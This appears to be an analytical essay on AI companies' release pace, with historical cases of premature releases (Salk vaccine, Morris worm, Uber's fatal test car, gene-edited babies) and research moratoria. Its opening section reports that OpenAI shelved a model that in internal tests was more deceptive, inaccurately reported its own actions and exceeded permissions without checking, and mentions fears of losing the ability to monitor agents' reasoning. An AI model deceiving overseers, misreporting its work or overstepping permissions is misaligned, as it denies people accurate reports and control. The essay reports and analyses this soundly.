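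David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. After resigning, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought was needed. He objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which he described as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, and he wanted safeguards closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

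Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

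In an open letter on 8 October, the three said they had acted within the norms of the time and had spoken to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a news story about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. They also said that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told an executive, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

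OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* has the full statement.

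Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an outside investigator, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose conclusions it dislikes. OpenAI has not said what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot check whether the rule was clear or applied evenly. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees who do not know what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to talk less to outside evaluators. It is too early to tell whether that has happened.

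An earlier case is just as hard to judge. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

Public departures overrepresent dissatisfied employees, because satisfied ones have little reason to post about their jobs and reporters have little reason to write about them. People also leave for several reasons at once. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, suspected that many of the colleagues who resigned in 2024 shared his worries, but he could not speak for all of them (Fortune, 2024). Worried employees may also be undercounted. Current and former OpenAI staff complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements stopped them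 from warning the public, and many employees own shares that could lose value if they did. So the number of public resignations gives almost no idea of how many people inside a company think it is moving too fast. Robinson's account deserves more weight than that number because he went through the safety findings for a dozen launches as part of his job.

### Launches that OpenAI held back

OpenAI also held back two models in 2026. On 7 August it said it was delaying Astra because hackers might use the model to overwhelm human defenders. The company had also paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. It released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra.

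OpenAI shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. On 28 September it said the model had not met its standards. In internal tests the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, had sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and had tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These are the faults that matter in an agent, and the tests changed the decision even though the company had planned a launch.

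The decision came at about the same time as the three dismissals, which suggests that OpenAI was still listening to its safety staff at least sometimes. But ignoring them would have been unusually risky then, because more than 15 states were investigating the company over Hugging Face and Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of development that month. Companies also have more reason to publicise a model they held back than one they hurried, so their announcements are not a representative sample of their release decisions.

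The decision was also easier because OpenAI gave up only one launch and kept most of what it had spent on the model. It planned to find the cause of the problems, train the behaviour out and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Stopping would have been much harder if the fault had been in the base model.

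## What happened when earlier technologies were released too soon?

Companies have sold AI agents for only a few years, too short a time to know what harm most of their hurried releases will do. Four older cases can be traced from the first warnings to the rules that followed. They involve a polio vaccine, a computer program that copied itself, a self-driving test car and the first gene-edited children.

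### A vaccine licensed in a day

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine gave 80–90% protection. They had tested it on nearly two million children, in what *Fool's-gold science* calls the largest public health experiment in history. The US government licensed the vaccine the same day, under political pressure (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*). The pressure is understandable, since there were about 16,000 cases of paralytic polio a year before the vaccine, according to the Mayo Clinic.

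Manufacturers made Salk's vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. Swedish researchers, including Sven Gard, had presented evidence that his method was ineffective, but Salk did not make the changes they wanted. Other critics objected to his use of a particularly virulent strain, as History of Vaccines' *Jonas Salk, MD* recounts. The trial showed that the vaccine worked when made properly, but factories could still make it incorrectly. The government could not check each batch, so it relied on the manufacturers.

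One of them, Cutter Laboratories in California, sent out vaccine containing live virus. About 400,000 people, mostly young schoolchildren, received Cutter's vaccine within ten days, and roughly 120,000 of the doses were contaminated. Paralysis began four to ten days after the injection, often in the injected arm. Most of the injections had been given by the time doctors could see a pattern. Cutter withdrew the vaccine on 27 April, 15 days after the government licensed it.

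Dhawan and colleagues count 164 people with severe paralysis and 10 deaths. The victims included relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children. The Public Health Service's first report, summarised in Time's *Cutter Verdict*, found polio in 79 vaccinated children and 90 of their contacts. *The Cutter Incident* gives 40,000 cases, with 200 children paralysed. Much of the difference probably comes from what each source counted as a case, because most infected children recovered after a brief illness.

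The Public Health Service traced the trouble to six of Cutter's 17 lots and also blamed its own safety tests, which it then drastically revised. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* says the incident led to modern federal rules for vaccine manufacture.

The other lasting change came from the courts. Two families sued Cutter, whose lawyers showed that all five companies making the vaccine had struggled to kill the virus completely, according to PharmTech's *Companies, Courts, and Cutter Case*. The jury voted 10 to 2 that Cutter had not been negligent. But it also voted 11 to 1 that Cutter had broken an implied promise that its product was fit to use, and awarded the families $147,300, according to Time's *Cutter in Court*. Another 44 people were preparing claims.

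Cutter appealed, arguing that such strict liability would slow the development of new medicines. The California District Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960). The court said the argument might have merit if a vaccine had failed to protect someone, but gave it little weight when the vaccine had caused the disease. After this ruling, a drug company that had taken reasonable care could still have to pay for the harm, so it had more to lose by releasing a product too soon.

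### A program that copied itself

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University with no competitor and no launch date, released a worm, a program that spreads between computers on its own. He said he wanted to find out how big the internet was. According to an FBI account quoted in Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out*, he released it by hacking into a computer at MIT from his terminal at Cornell, which suggests that he expected somebody to object.

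The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, investigated the incident. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) describes how the worm exploited flaws in a mail program and in a program for looking up other users, guessed passwords, and moved between computers that their owners had set to trust one another. Some of these weaknesses were already known. An earlier study had guessed up to 30% of passwords from the account name and a couple of variations. Managers at research sites had often chosen convenience over security anyway.

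According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, Morris's program went wrong because it kept reinfecting the same machines until the copies used up the machines' capacity. The first reports came at nine in the evening. By early morning the worm had reached thousands of computers, including some at NASA and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but cut them off from the fixes that researchers were posting online. University experts had removed the worm from most sites by Friday evening, two days after it appeared.

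Nobody counted the computers that the Morris worm infected. The usual estimate, which the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) still repeats, is 6,000 of the 60,000 then on the internet. GAO traced this figure to a guess that 10% of the machines at MIT were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought the true number was between 1,000 and 3,000.

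The same researcher estimated the total cost at $100,000 to $10 million. The lower figure must be too low, because NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore alone reported combined losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time.

The worm destroyed no files and revealed no passwords. Experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase data, or stay hidden for weeks while it altered files. Morris had no way to stop the worm once it was spreading, and the damage was mild largely because he had not written it to do anything worse.

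In mid-November the Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), a five-person centre that could call on more than 100 specialists. CERT was supposed to coordinate the response to the next attack and share information about flaws, but it had no authority to make anyone install a fix. In February 1989 the Internet Activities Board, a technical group, stated that disrupting the network or wasting its resources was unethical.

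A federal law against computer crime had existed since 1986, but no prosecutor had tried it on a case like the Morris worm. GAO doubted that the law clearly applied, since it did not define "access" and a program that only slowed a computer might not count as preventing its use. Prosecutors used it anyway, and Morris became the first person convicted under it, according to EasyTechJunkie's *What Is the Morris Worm?*. The judge gave him a fine, probation and community service.

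### Uber's test car in Tempe

In 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Uber had offered free rides in its test cars until the previous November, but the cars were not yet a product. Other people on the road had not agreed to take part in the test. On the night of 18 March one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road.

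The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds before the collision from the car's data. This table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
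| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, but does not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | It sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It sees a bicycle fully in the car's path, too late to steer around, and holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and begins to slow the car gently |
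| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object instead of someone steadily crossing the road. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, because it trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that did so. But its software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

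Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to act. If a crash was by then unavoidable, the software was designed not to brake hard just to soften the impact. Uber told investigators that it had disabled emergency braking to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018).

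The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the results probably overstate how well the system would have worked. Uber and Volvo turned Volvo's system off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. They solved both problems after the crash.

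The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again one second before it. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee would have sat beside her. Uber had introduced a tablet that made it easier to record events during a trip, and told the NTSB that using one operator allowed it to run more test cars. Uber had cameras inside the cars and rarely checked the recordings, but it still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year and dismissed nine of them.

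The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, mostly minor, while driving themselves. In one, an operator had to take over to avoid a head-on collision.

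Uber's main rival was Waymo, a sister company of Google. By November 2017, Waymo was testing cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. The rivalry may well have made Uber want more cars on the road, but the NTSB's findings do not mention it. The switch to a single operator is better evidence that Uber was hurrying, because the company said it made the switch in order to expand.

Arizona had not asked Uber for a safety plan before testing began, and the federal road safety agency neither tested nor certified self-driving cars. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. When the NTSB reported, 20 months after the crash, Arizona still had no process for reviewing companies' safety plans. The NTSB recommended that the state review each company's plan before allowing tests and that the federal agency require safety reports, but it cannot enforce its recommendations.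 Uber took more precautions when it resumed testing in December 2018. It used two operators, left Volvo's braking on and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

The industry's next serious accident happened in San Francisco. In August 2023 California let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours, over the objections of the city's fire chief. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Within weeks California suspended Cruise's permits. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the accident.

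Uber sold its self-driving division, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024, partly because of the cost. As of 2026, Waymo carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. The accidents did not help its rivals catch up, but Waymo also started earlier and had a very rich parent company, so its survival does not prove that caution leads to success.

### The first gene-edited children

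In November 2018, news broke that twin girls had been born in China from embryos edited by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that HIV relies on to infect people. The fathers in his study had HIV, but a standard fertility procedure already prevented them from passing it on. The edit was meant to protect the children from catching the virus later in life, and they could pass the edit on to their own children.

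*Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2018) points out that much of the world already prohibited heritable changes to human genes. He Jiankui knew the arguments against making them. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, reports that at a meeting in California in early 2017, He said it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. Five weeks later he applied to a hospital for ethical approval to do it. That July, with the study under way, he told a conference that researchers should proceed slowly because a single failure could kill the whole field.

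In his application, He Jiankui promised the greatest advance since in vitro fertilisation, and noted that IVF had won a Nobel Prize. He also hoped to build a business, and MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR baby maker explored starting a business in designer baby tourism* (2019) describes his idea for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand. An official Chinese investigation concluded that he had acted in pursuit of "personal fame and gain", but it published no evidence. Ryan Ferrell, his publicist, thought he cared little for wealth except as a way to change things. Fame seems to have been the stronger motive, though Ferrell was not a neutral witness.

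Ferrell listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Several objected. Matthew Porteus, a doctor at Stanford, spent at least half an hour telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had talked him out of it. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, warned He Jiankui about the risk to the child but asked not to be kept informed. In *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, Choi and Marchione (2019) found from emails that Mello stayed on as an adviser to He Jiankui's company.

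Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that scientists who had kept quiet said they had not been sure what He Jiankui intended. It was also unclear whom they should have told. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who can act alone first share their reasoning with others, and to some extent He Jiankui did. He heard strong objections but carried on. No adviser is publicly known to have alerted an authority that could have stopped him.

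One of the two girls still had a working copy of the gene, so she did not get the protection from HIV that the experiment was meant to provide. Another woman in the study was already pregnant with an edited embryo when He Jiankui presented his results. He lost his university post and the leadership of his company, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, as The Scientist reports. China tightened its rules on human embryos, and a World Health Organization panel called for a registry of human gene-editing research.

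People still disagree about whether the earlier norm was clear enough. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" if they met strict criteria. When Alta Charo, a member of the committee, asked He Jiankui about the criteria after the news broke, he said he had met all of them. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, thinks the committee did not set a clear enough limit. Charo doubts that a call for a ban would have stopped He. She may be right about him, but a plain ban would have made it harder for the people he consulted to treat the plan as a matter of judgement.

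### Comparing the harms

| Case | Could anyone undo the harm? | Was there a rule or norm beforehand? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter vaccine | No, but withdrawal prevented more | Yes, and the vaccine had passed the required tests | The victims, then Cutter through damages |
| Morris worm | Mostly, within days | A law that nobody had tried on a worm | The infected sites, then Morris through his conviction |
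| Uber's test car | No | Company rules, seldom enforced, and very few from the state | Herzberg. The operator was later convicted, but prosecutors did not charge Uber |
| Gene-edited children | No, and they may pass the changes on | Yes, though with some ambiguity | The children, who carry the risk, and He Jiankui through prison |

A recall helps only if the harm shows up before the product has all been used. Cutter's vaccine was recalled, but its makers and the government had distributed it so fast that doctors had already given most of the injections. Suppose doctors had vaccinated a tenth of the children first and waited two weeks. If the bad doses had been evenly spread, about 16 people would have suffered severe paralysis instead of 164, and those cases would probably have been enough to raise the alarm. Waiting would have added little risk in April, before the summer polio season. Of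 the four cases, this one provides the best argument for staged release, but the argument depends on the harm appearing quickly. An AI agent with a fault that takes months to emerge could still pass a two-week wait.

Existing rules did not prevent these failures. Cutter's vaccine met a government standard, but the tests could not reliably find live virus. Uber had a sensible ban on phones, but nobody was checking the videos. The norm against editing embryos was the best known of the three, but it depended on a scientist choosing to obey it. A company's safety framework can also fail through poor tests, weak enforcement or a decision-maker who believes his own project meets the criteria.

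Later punishment is also a weak deterrent for people who expect praise. Bill Efcavitch, a scientist who knew of the gene-editing plan early on, thought the plan was more likely to get He Jiankui "demonized" than "lionized". Yet when Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, met He on the morning the story broke, she found him surprised by the criticism. The Cutter ruling probably had more effect on later behaviour than He Jiankui's prison sentence, because every drug company then knew in advance that it might have to pay damages.

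These four cases cannot show how often early release ends badly, because they are famous for having ended badly. Dhawan and colleagues' survey of laboratory accidents has the same problem. It found 70 reported escapes of dangerous microbes since 1901, of which 80% caused illness in the community. Escapes that infect nobody may never be noticed or reported, so the share of all escapes that cause illness could be lower. Similarly, a company that skips a month of testing without causing harm has no reason to announce it. Some harmful releases also stay hidden. Another manufacturer, Wyeth, was responsible for 37 cases of polio from its own version of Salk's vaccine, according to Dhawan and colleagues, and the report on them stayed confidential.

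The Salk vaccine from manufacturers other than Cutter is an example of a hurried release that turned out well. The government licensed these manufacturers in the same rush, when they too were having trouble killing the virus, and among them only Wyeth's vaccine is known to have caused an outbreak. Polio cases then fell dramatically, and the United States had none in 2023, though this was partly due to an oral vaccine introduced in the 1960s. Before vaccination, polio paralysed as many Americans every four days, on average, as Cutter's mistake did in total. Waiting years for a perfect manufacturing process would have been far worse than releasing the vaccine when they did.

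But the authorities could have delayed the vaccine by weeks rather than years. They licensed it in a day, and a few more weeks of checks in the spring of 1955 might have caught Cutter's bad lots and done little harm. Some of the time saved by rushing was lost anyway when the authorities suspended the whole vaccination programme on 8 May.

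## When have researchers held back, and did it last?

Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back research before it hurt anyone. American physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission out of print in 1939 but failed because one laboratory would not wait. They succeeded in 1940. Biologists paused experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and on bird flu in 2012. Since 2024, biologists have been trying to prevent the creation of an organism that nobody can make yet.

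### Fission, 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, and by 1935 he was proposing that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses the physicists' letters and cables to reconstruct what followed.

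In January 1939 Szilard learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep their work on the question secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative. Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions.

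Only two groups were then doing the crucial experiment to test whether fission releases neutrons, one at Columbia and the other under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that the Americans might agree on secrecy, and that he would send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris about his own fission research but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

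Columbia had found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to cooperate.

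The French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had seen a news report that the Carnegie group had already detected neutrons from uranium. Szilard cabled back to explain that those neutrons appeared seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction, but Joliot-Curie decided to publish anyway. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

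Joliot-Curie had several reasons to refuse. He believed in open science, needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power research and, like Bohr and Fermi, thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone else would keep quiet, since as far as he knew the plan came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Joliot-Curie's decision partly resembles the race driven by fear of missing out in Choi and colleagues' model, although better information might not have changed his mind. He also doubted that anyone could stop Germany from getting manuscripts that were circulating in four countries.

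Szilard tried again after war broke out. In February 1940 he withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection to weapons, published the first step in making it, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested.

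Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then found a method that worked. As chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium, he asked journal editors, on his own initiative, to send it every paper on fission. The subcommittee approved harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks he had stopped sensitive fission papers from appearing in American journals, without government help.

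The physicists restricted publication but continued the research. Physics Today (2012) quotes a physicist who wrote after the war that free research in the field "ceased abruptly in 1941" and that the work continued in secret. Government secrecy rules replaced the physicists' own restrictions, and many of the physicists built the atomic bomb under those rules.

### Did the censorship mislead Germany?

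One of the results withheld in 1940 was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was a cheap candidate. Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a reactor. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe got 7.5, and Germany gave up on graphite. It depended instead on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly interrupted the supply, as *Piles of piles* (2020) describes. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

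*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this. Park, Herzele and Koeth recalculated the wartime measurements and found that Germany's best industrial graphite was unsuitable. Boron impurities raised its neutron absorption to 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the purest American graphite. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the project in February 1942, but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany was also desperately short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because it needed coke to make steel.

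The Americans only just succeeded with graphite themselves. A chain reaction sustains itself when the ratio of neutrons in each generation to those in the one before is at least 1. In May 1942 a test pile reached 0.995, using graphite made from an unusually pure petroleum coke that Pennsylvania happened to produce.

Park and colleagues argue convincingly that Fermi's figure would have made little difference to Germany in 1942, because German researchers would still have needed clean coke. Their argument is weaker for 1940, when the figure could have given Germany a reason to start looking for some. Even so, withholding that one number probably had much less effect than people have traditionally claimed. Turner's paper on plutonium is a better example of research worth withholding, although nobody knows what Germany would have done with it.

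### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They were most worried about experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would insert DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Several signatories worked with these methods and were delaying their own research.

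The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), they agreed that research should continue under stringent guidelines, and their conclusions influenced the rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. Those rules required experiments judged riskier to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them.

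Any laboratory that had learned the technique could have broken the moratorium, and at first only colleagues were watching. Researchers had asked for time to assess the danger, and they resumed once they had rules for handling it. The NIH rules had more force than the moratorium because the agency funded much of the research and could withdraw its grants, and universities had to set up committees to review experiments. Private companies could ignore the rules, although many promised to follow them. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the rules in stages as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated.

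Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA object that the scientists were judging the safety of their own work, with little say for the public. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. This probably made agreement easier, because biologists could agree within a few days on how to contain a bacterium, but no one could have settled what people should do with human genes. That question stayed open, and He Jiankui later decided on his own to create gene-edited babies.

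Public involvement can restrict research without banning it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments while a panel of residents studied them. After several months the panel decided the work could go ahead with some extra precautions.

### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The NIH had funded both groups. In December a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

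In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both group leaders, announced they would stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The attempt to censor the papers failed much sooner, because nobody had a workable way to share the details with public health researchers while keeping them from everyone else. A World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and the advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised versions. Both papers had appeared in full by June.

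Other laboratories could have continued the experiments, but the field was small, the work needed expensive facilities, and many researchers depended on the same few funders. The signatories ended the pause in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to review the issue. They added that researchers should not resume in countries that had not yet decided on their rules, which then included the United States.

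US policy since then has worked mainly through funding. In October 2014 the government stopped paying for new experiments expected to make flu and two related kinds of coronavirus more dangerous or easier to spread. It replaced this funding ban with case-by-case review in December 2017. In 2024 it issued a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to rewrite the policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The Congressional Research Service warns that a moratorium in one country can encourage scientists to move to another.

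### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, but in December 2024 *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, called on scientists not to make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

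Immune systems recognise many threats by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators might not be able to eat it. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient found only in laboratories, but someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily.

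Most of the group had begun as sceptics, and some had made creating such an organism a long-term goal. That probably made their 2024 warning more persuasive than earlier ones. Smith (2025) recalls in *Opening remarks*, a talk to a National Academies workshop, that a letter in *Science* had raised the danger in 1992. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related research. The 2024 warning came with a technical report of about 300 pages and was signed by people who might otherwise have done the work.

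Researchers responded quickly. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against making mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. They had met at Asilomar, 50 years after the meeting there on recombinant DNA.

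Funders and official bodies have done less. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life. The main British public funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but no major scientific body had adopted one by February 2026. In July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had still not set out a policy.

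Scientists find it easier to agree that nobody should make a mirror bacterium than to agree on which steps towards one to forbid. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that makes proteins, could help companies produce useful drugs, because the body breaks down mirror molecules slowly. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert whom Ireland interviewed, would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, but said he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell.

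The danger is also uncertain. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) reports that some scientists doubt anyone could make a mirror organism soon. Fady's organisation wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria, which they could do without making any.

The agreement has held for two years, but nobody has yet been able to break it. Adamala and colleagues estimate that nobody will be able to create mirror life for at least a decade, and researchers can still make mirror molecules without creating organisms, so they give up little by waiting. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, worry that someone might later go ahead because they reject the warnings, trust in containment or want a weapon. They advise the United States to work openly with China now, because secrecy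 could start a race and it might be too late to contain mirror life after the first successful experiment.

### What restraint seems to need

| Case | Who proposed it | Who could break it | How others could check | How long it lasted | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard and friends | Mainly the Paris group | They could read the journals | A few weeks | Joliot-Curie published |
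| Fission, 1940 | Szilard, then Breit | Any physicist with a result | Editors sent papers to Breit | About a year | The government took over |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg and ten colleagues | Any laboratory with the technique | Through colleagues, then the NIH | Seven months, then years of rules | Researchers agreed on precautions, and their fears eased |
| Bird flu | 39 flu researchers | Other flu laboratories | Mostly on trust | About a year | Signatories thought governments had had enough time |
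| Mirror life | 38 scientists | Nobody yet | Through funders and published research | Two years so far | Still in force |

The successful cases share several conditions, though none has all of them in full:

- few groups could do the work;
- those groups had a similar picture of the danger;
- funders or journals controlled something the researchers needed;
- the restraint had a time limit, or at least a promise that it would end;
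- waiting cost the researchers little.

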